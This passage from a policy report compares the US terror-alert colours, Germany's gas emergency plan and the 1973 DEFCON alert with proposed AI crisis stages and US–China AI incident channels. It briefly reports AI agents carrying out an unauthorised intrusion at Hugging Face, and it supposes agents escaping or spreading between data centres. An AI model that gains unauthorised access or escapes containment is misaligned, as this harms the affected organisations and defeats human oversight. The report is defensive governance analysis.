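People also suspected that officials used the alerts for political gain. The sociologist Robb Willer (2004) tested part of this idea in *The Effects of Government-Issued Terror Warnings on Presidential Approval Ratings*. He used time-series regressions to compare 26 federal terror warnings with 131 Gallup polls taken between February 2001 and May 2004. On average, Bush's approval rose by 2.75 percentage points in the week after a warning. Approval of his handling of the economy also rose, although a terror warning contains no information about the economy.

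A single poll of about 1,000 people has a margin of error of around three points, so one poll after any one warning could not reliably detect an effect of this size. Willer needed the whole series to find it. His results were inconclusive about how long the effect lasted, and they cover only one president in the unusual years around the 2001 attacks and the invasion of Iraq. Alarming news might also have caused both a warning and a rise in support. Even if the warnings did help Bush, officials may not have issued them for that reason.

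Osama bin Laden released a new video just before the 2004 presidential election. Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security, wrote in his 2009 memoir, *The Test of Our Times*, that Attorney General John Ashcroft and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld pressed unsuccessfully that weekend for a higher alert level. Ridge saw no intelligence to justify it and wondered whether the argument was about security or politics.

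Townsend, who had led the discussion, denied that politics played any part, and Rumsfeld's spokesman called the story nonsense. Ridge later said he had not meant to accuse his colleagues of playing politics. His account is therefore weak evidence that anyone attempted manipulation and no evidence that anyone succeeded. It is better evidence that the system could not settle such disputes. With firm criteria and a written record, Ridge could have pointed to the missing evidence, and his colleagues could have defended their view without anyone guessing at their motives.

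### The replacement

In April 2011 the department replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which had two levels, "elevated" and "imminent". Each alert would include as specific a description of the threat as possible and instructions for the people concerned, and would expire on a stated date unless the department extended it.

The old system stayed at yellow because officials had to decide to end an alert, whereas an expiry date makes them decide whether to continue it. But this works only if renewal requires new evidence. In December 2015 the department added bulletins, a milder notice for general threats, and for years it issued one after another with little interruption. An AI stage that lapsed after 30 days could also be renewed repeatedly if a minister only had to sign the same form again.

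### Lessons for AI stages

The two systems differ most in how clearly they connect a level to a decision or a duty.

| Part of a stage | German gas plan | US colours |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Legal definitions and published indicators, with room for judgement | General factors, without firm criteria |
| Deciding authority | The economy ministry, or the whole government for an emergency | The Secretary of Homeland Security, with no set procedure for consulting the White House |
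| Duties | Reports and crisis meetings, with rationing only in an emergency | Measures for federal agencies and general advice for the public |
| Time limit | Only at the emergency level | None |
| Way down | The ministry ends a level when its indicators disappear | No working rule |

The number of levels explains very little of how the two schemes performed. Germany has used two of its three levels, and the national American level moved only between yellow and orange. Airports would not have known what to do if there had been a sixth colour, and Germany would not have ended its alert sooner if its plan had only two levels. The Institute for Security and Technology's six-level scale for AI is more like the American system than the German one, because its levels carry no duties. A scheme with two well-defined stages would be more useful than that scale alone.

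Naming the official who decides helps even when that official chooses badly. Critics of Germany's low gas storage, for example, know that they must persuade the economy minister. Ridge was formally responsible for the US terrorism warnings, but he said several powerful colleagues tried to influence the decision. An AI scheme would need one person who declares a stage and a published list of the people that person must consult.

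### Where the comparison with AI fails

Gas crises develop slowly. Even at the high withdrawal rate of 3 December, a net 2.02 TWh a day, Germany's remaining 121.7 TWh of stored gas would have lasted 60 days. The ministry could take nine days to declare an alert in June 2022 because the market was still coping. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents carried out their main intrusion at Hugging Face in three days, so a decision at the German pace would have come almost a week too late. An AI scheme would therefore need a crisis team in place before declaring a level, whereas Germany could assemble its team afterwards.

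The danger from AI is also much harder to measure than a gas shortage. Operators can report the amount of gas in storage to a hundredth of a percentage point every day, and experts still disagree about whether it is enough. There is no similar measure for loss of control of AI, because tests can mislead and incidents can go undetected. As with terrorism, officials have to judge incomplete evidence about something that may be concealing its actions. They have one advantage over counterterrorism officials, because AI developers can keep detailed logs of what their models do and assessors can inspect them.

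Another difference is that gas became more expensive as it became scarce, so factories used less of it without being ordered to. A more dangerous AI model does not become more expensive to use, and it may attract more customers because the abilities that worry officials often make it more useful. Germany could leave most of its response at the lower levels to the market. An AI scheme could not rely on prices to reduce the danger, so its lower stages would need more compulsory duties than Germany's.

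## Alerts between rival states: the 1973 nuclear alert and AI incident channels

The German gas plan and the American terrorism colours guided people at home, but foreign governments also watch when a great power raises its alert level, and they often cannot tell a precaution from preparation for an attack. Moving bombers to safer bases protects them from a first strike, but it can also look like the first step towards launching one. If the rival then raises its own alert, each side has more reason to fear an attack, even if neither wants a war.

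### The American alert of October 1973

The Pentagon created the DEFCON scale in 1959 so that commanders could coordinate increases in readiness, as Burr and Kimball (2022) explain in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*. On the night of 24 October 1973, US officials raised the alert level of American forces worldwide from the usual DEFCON 4 to DEFCON 3.

Israel was at war with Egypt and Syria, and its army had trapped Egypt's Third Army despite a ceasefire. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Nixon that Moscow might act alone to enforce the ceasefire. Burr and Kimball call this threat a bluff. Mosaic's *Newly Translated Documents Reveal the Extent of the Soviet Union's Escalation* (2018) adds another trigger for the alert, intelligence reports of a Soviet ship that the Americans believed was carrying nuclear weapons.

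Nixon took no part in the decision to move to DEFCON 3. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, tried to reach him at 9:50 pm, but the White House chief of staff refused to wake him, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept*. Burr and Kimball write that Nixon was drunk. Senior officials met at 10:40 pm and adopted the alert about 50 minutes later.

The National Interest's *In 1973, America and Russia Almost Fought a Nuclear War over Syria* reports that B-52 bombers left Guam for bases in the United States and paratroopers prepared to deploy. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, 99.5% of US intercontinental missiles were on high alert during this period.

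### How Moscow read it

Kissinger and his colleagues doubted that Soviet leaders would notice the alert quickly enough, but Soviet intelligence reported it almost at once. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, met at 11:30 the next morning, Moscow time. Victor Israelyan, a foreign ministry official who attended, described the meeting in The Christian Science Monitor 20 years later.

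Brezhnev was indignant. He thought his letter had proposed joint action with the Americans, and he could not see what it had to do with the alert. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, wanted to mobilise in response, and the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, recommended calling up 50,000 to 70,000 men. Most of the others did not want to risk a war. Brezhnev then suggested not responding, and most of the Politburo agreed.

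Israelyan attributes this calm mainly to the lack of Soviet preparation. The general staff had no plan to intervene, and even Grechko admitted the army was not ready. If it had been ready, Andropov and Grechko would have had a stronger case. Preparation speeds up whatever leaders decide to do, including a mistaken response to a rival's alert.

Ten days later Kissinger told the Soviet ambassador that the White House had made a "significant mistake" by rushing into the alert, and that Nixon should first have contacted Brezhnev again, through diplomatic channels or the direct line between the two capitals. This account comes from the ambassador's journal, Dobrynin (1973), *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger*. Kissinger was trying to repair relations, so he may have exaggerated his regret.

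Kissinger later wrote that the alert had to shock Moscow out of sending troops. Moscow sent none, but if Israelyan is right, the Politburo had never approved sending them. According to *Multipolar Nuclear Dynamics in the Middle East* (2008), a study held by the US Defense Department, the American signalling was useless. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Bunk, calls the episode "probably the most dangerous moment" of the second half of the Cold War. Both judgements could be correct, because an alert can achieve nothing and still create a serious risk.

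The direct line was working, and Brezhnev had already used it during the war to protest Israeli ceasefire violations, but American officials still raised the alert first. To avoid this with AI, two governments would need a rule as well as a direct line, for example that neither takes a visible military or network measure before asking the other what is happening.

### Signals that misfire

Four years earlier, in October 1969, Nixon had ordered a secret alert that raised the readiness of nuclear forces, hoping to worry Moscow into helping to end the Vietnam War. Sagan and Suri's *The Madman Nuclear Alert* treats the order as a signal meant for Moscow and Hanoi. Washington did not explain the alert, so the Soviets had to interpret it themselves, and they did not help. Burr and Kimball suggest that they may have found it pointless or not credible, since the two countries were not in a crisis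 at the time.

Military exercises can also alarm a rival state. In November 1983, during a period of high tension, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Historians disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack. Podvig (2025) warns more generally that false alarms and command errors become more dangerous when tension is high.

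An order can also do more than its author intended. The last worldwide move to DEFCON 3 came on 11 September 2001, in response to attacks by a group of hijackers. Smithsonian Magazine lists side effects of the order, including putting bomber and missile bases on short notice and restricting the movements of the president and vice president. Later researchers cite Sagan's *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management* (1985), among other studies, on how poorly large organisations process information in a crisis. An official who declares an AI readiness stage should therefore have a list of every action it will set off, including those visible from abroad.

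### How AI measures could look from abroad

Measures to contain an AI system are at least as ambiguous as bomber movements.

| What a rival sees | If it is an accident | If it is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres go offline or lose their outside connections | Engineers are containing a model | The state is hiding a training run or protecting it from sabotage |
| A cross-border cable or network link closes | Officials are stopping an agent from spreading | The state is shielding itself before a cyberattack |
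| The state takes control of private compute | Officials need chips for defence or testing | The state is concentrating chips to gain a decisive lead |

An invented example shows how much a message could help. Suppose officials in one country think there is a 5% chance that a rival is secretly racing for dominance in AI. They then see the rival isolate its largest data centres. They believe that a racing government would do this 80% of the time and any other government 10% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a race:

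(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%.

The next table shows how that estimate changes with further evidence.

| Further evidence | Chance of it if racing | Chance of it if not racing | Probability of a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because no channel exists | – | – | 30% |
| A message says that there has been an accident | 50% | 90% | 19% |
| A channel exists but no message arrives | 50% | 10% | 68% |
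| Inspectors confirm the accident | 10% | 90% | 4.5% |

A message helps only moderately because a racing government could send the same one. Inspection is harder to fake, so it helps far more. Silence is the worst result, since an honest government would probably have used the channel. Two governments that announced a channel and then failed to staff it could trust each other less than if they had announced nothing.

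### Deterrence by disabling AI projects

One influential strategy makes misreading a rival's actions more dangerous. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the leading powers already deter each other through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name imitates mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

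Their argument starts with a state racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. If the state loses control of the system, its rivals are in danger. If it keeps control, it could dominate them. The rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project in either case, and any state that expects this has less reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues think that sabotage is fairly easy and that burying data centres would be slow and expensive. They set out a ladder of actions:

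1. spying on developers' staff, devices and buildings;
2. covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run or making chips fail more often;
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants;
4. physical attacks on the same sites;
5. wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Containment conflicts with this strategy. A developer that cuts a data centre off from the internet to hold a dangerous model inside also shuts out foreign spies and hackers. A rival that relied on the first three steps might then feel it had to choose between the fourth step and doing nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumours of hardened data centres could cause alarm, and they want states to agree not to build them. But such an agreement would need an exception for isolating a model during an accident, or it would discourage one of the most useful safety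 measures.

The most serious objection is that neither side can tell which actions would cross the threshold. Radar can detect a missile launch, but training a model that could upset the balance of power looks much like training a commercial one. A state could attack a harmless project, or wait until it was too late to sabotage a dangerous one. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that defining thresholds and signalling intent are "wicked problems" that no technical fix will settle.

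They propose that states deliberately maintain the standoff, as the nuclear powers did. States would publicise the escalation ladder so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war, and would build data centres far from cities. The threat of sabotage would also give each state leverage to demand inspections, which could distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services. AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections without revealing trade secrets.

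This reply describes the conditions for stability but doesn't show that they exist. The paper calls AI inspectors speculative, and it dismisses a voluntary moratorium partly because nobody could verify one. The same lack of verification would make it hard to know when sabotage was justified.

A policy of covert sabotage would also make it even harder to tell an attack from a loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues favor covert sabotage because training runs often fail for no clear reason, which hides the attack. But a developer that could not tell sabotage from a fault might conclude that its own model was out of control and start an emergency response. After a real loss of control, officials might blame a foreign power.

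### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have begun to deal with this problem. At the end of a summit in Washington on 25 September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' texts, which are nearly identical apart from the American term "super intelligence".

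The leaders' own remarks differed more. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", while Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the talks covered uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. But according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026), the White House text did not specify how the channel would operate, which agencies would run it or which incidents would require its use.

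In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each country first needs a domestic system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents. He said the two governments must then agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign the job to technical staff. The July breach supports his view that domestic reporting should come first. Before 20 July, Washington could not have told Beijing whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI itself did not know.

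The threshold for sending an alert is unsettled. Triolo expects one trigger to be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's version would give earlier warning but could produce many trivial messages. Gomez and colleagues' criteria for international escalation offer a compromise, because they allow an alert without a full response. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, would want both countries' leaders to be told quickly about any incident that affected nuclear command systems.

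Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in major military actions. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and told a Fox News reporter that both countries wanted moderate safety rules. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi had urged the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's account is compatible with Bessent's but does not mention military decisions.

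TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the military agreement would work or who would check compliance. The two governments would have to define a "major" action and decide how much a person must do, since an officer who approves an AI system's plan in five seconds is involved but has little control over it.

Bessent also claimed that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, but the 2026 incidents in Australia, at Hugging Face and on US government websites involved American models. If officials assume that any incident involving a Chinese system is an attack, they may not believe Beijing when it reports an accident.

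### What is announced and what works

Britain has proposed a wider agreement. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The disclosure part could help most to prevent misreading, and the G20 includes both the United States and China. But as of early December the compact is still a plan for negotiations.

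| Arrangement | Announced | Not yet public |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | An exchange of views, with a further round in November | Any results |
| US–China incident channel | An agreement to create it | Agencies, contacts, threshold and starting date |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's account of an agreement | Definitions and checks |
| Manchester Compact | Britain's intention to seek it in 2027 | A text and signatories |

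The dialogue has advanced furthest. *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, links to a report of 11 November that the two countries had launched it. Neither government is known to have sent a message through the incident channel. They could show that the channel works, without revealing anything about an incident, by publishing the date of the first test message and the names of the offices at each end.

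In a separate study of nuclear near misses, Chatham House, a British research institute on international affairs, argues that the Moscow–Washington hotline gives an "illusion" that leaders can communicate when it matters. Even when the line works, distrust and faulty data remain, and individuals have sometimes prevented disaster by disobeying protocol. States therefore have good reason to build trust in the data as well, for instance by letting each side's technical staff examine the other's incident reports when there is no crisis.

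### Agreements written before a crisis

Chatham House recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements that governments draft in advance and adopt when a crisis makes them politically possible. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, which are used in cooling. American-led drafters had a full text ready years before governments were willing to adopt it.

To have an AI agreement ready for a crisis, governments would need to settle its scope and main obligations beforehand, build it in modules so that they could choose the parts that fitted the crisis, and rely on existing bodies to enforce it, at least at first. Agreed "red lines" could then activate particular modules. For example, if an AI agent crossed a border, one module might require a message within an hour, another an exchange of technical evidence, and a third a short halt to similar training runs in both countries.

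The Kigali comparison gives reason to hope that countries can draft shared language, but not that they can act quickly. Hydrofluorocarbons cause damage over decades, and countries could measure production. Chatham House accepts that large multilateral forums are too slow for an emergency, so it wants them to agree on language beforehand and governments to handle the crisis through private channels. It also points out that international organisations can write some protocols without a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI.

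An online essay of September 2026 predicts what would happen without such preparation. Its author expects a US president to become alarmed about superintelligence and call an emergency meeting, much as Kennedy did in the Cuban missile crisis. A "scramble" of two to four weeks would follow, then three phases:

1. an interim deal with China that buys about three months;
2. a durable agreement with verification;
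3. if people want it, the safe development of superintelligence.

The paper concludes that researchers should concentrate on tools that officials already trust, such as satellites, spies and inspectors, and leave elaborate verification technology until the interim deal brings in more money and staff. This is sensible for the first month, but some tools, like Germany's gas platform, take too long to build once a crisis has begun. The plan also depends on China accepting intrusive inspections within weeks, during a crisis in which each side suspects the other.

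The essay is mainly about slowing development, whereas Chatham House's agreements are for responding to a crisis. A system that spreads between data centres within a day would leave no time for a two-week scramble. The useful off-the-shelf documents for that case are much shorter: a notification form, a contact list and an agreed first question.

### What to announce and what to keep secret

A government does not have to treat every stage change in the same way.

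| Change | Best default | Cost of announcing | Cost of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drill or new shutdown equipment | Announce in advance | Small | A rival may mistake it for a real measure |
| Isolating a data centre after an escape | Tell the rival privately within hours | Reveals a weakness | The rival may suspect a hidden project |
| Cutting a cross-border link | Announce publicly, beforehand if possible | Public alarm, and a warning to the attacker if there is one | Foreign users lose service and may assume an attack |
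| Moving compute under state control | Announce the purpose and end date, and offer inspection | Invites political opposition and exposes some sites | Looks like a bid for dominance |
| Unrepaired flaws and shutdown commands | Keep secret | Helps attackers | Small |

The largest drawback of openness is that it helps rivals compete. A rival that learns the leading developer has stopped training knows it has a chance to catch up, and knows when engineers are too busy to watch for theft. Officials can reduce this risk by reporting that they have contained a system without revealing what the model can do or how long the halt will last. They must also accept that the news could leak, and Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on how well both sides protect sensitive information.

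Secrecy seldom lasts, which makes it riskier than it may seem. Soviet intelligence spotted the 1973 alert within hours. A data centre's customers would notice an outage even sooner, and China's coloured warnings are public by design. An explanation is less convincing after a rival has discovered a measure than before. Secrecy can also do direct harm if an AI agent has already reached the rival's networks, because the people there would not know what to look for.

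The right default for notifying a rival therefore depends on what the rival can see and whether the danger can reach it. Officials could set these defaults for each stage in peacetime and decide who may depart from them. In 1973 the president was asleep when officials decided how to answer Brezhnev, and no rule required them to call Moscow first.
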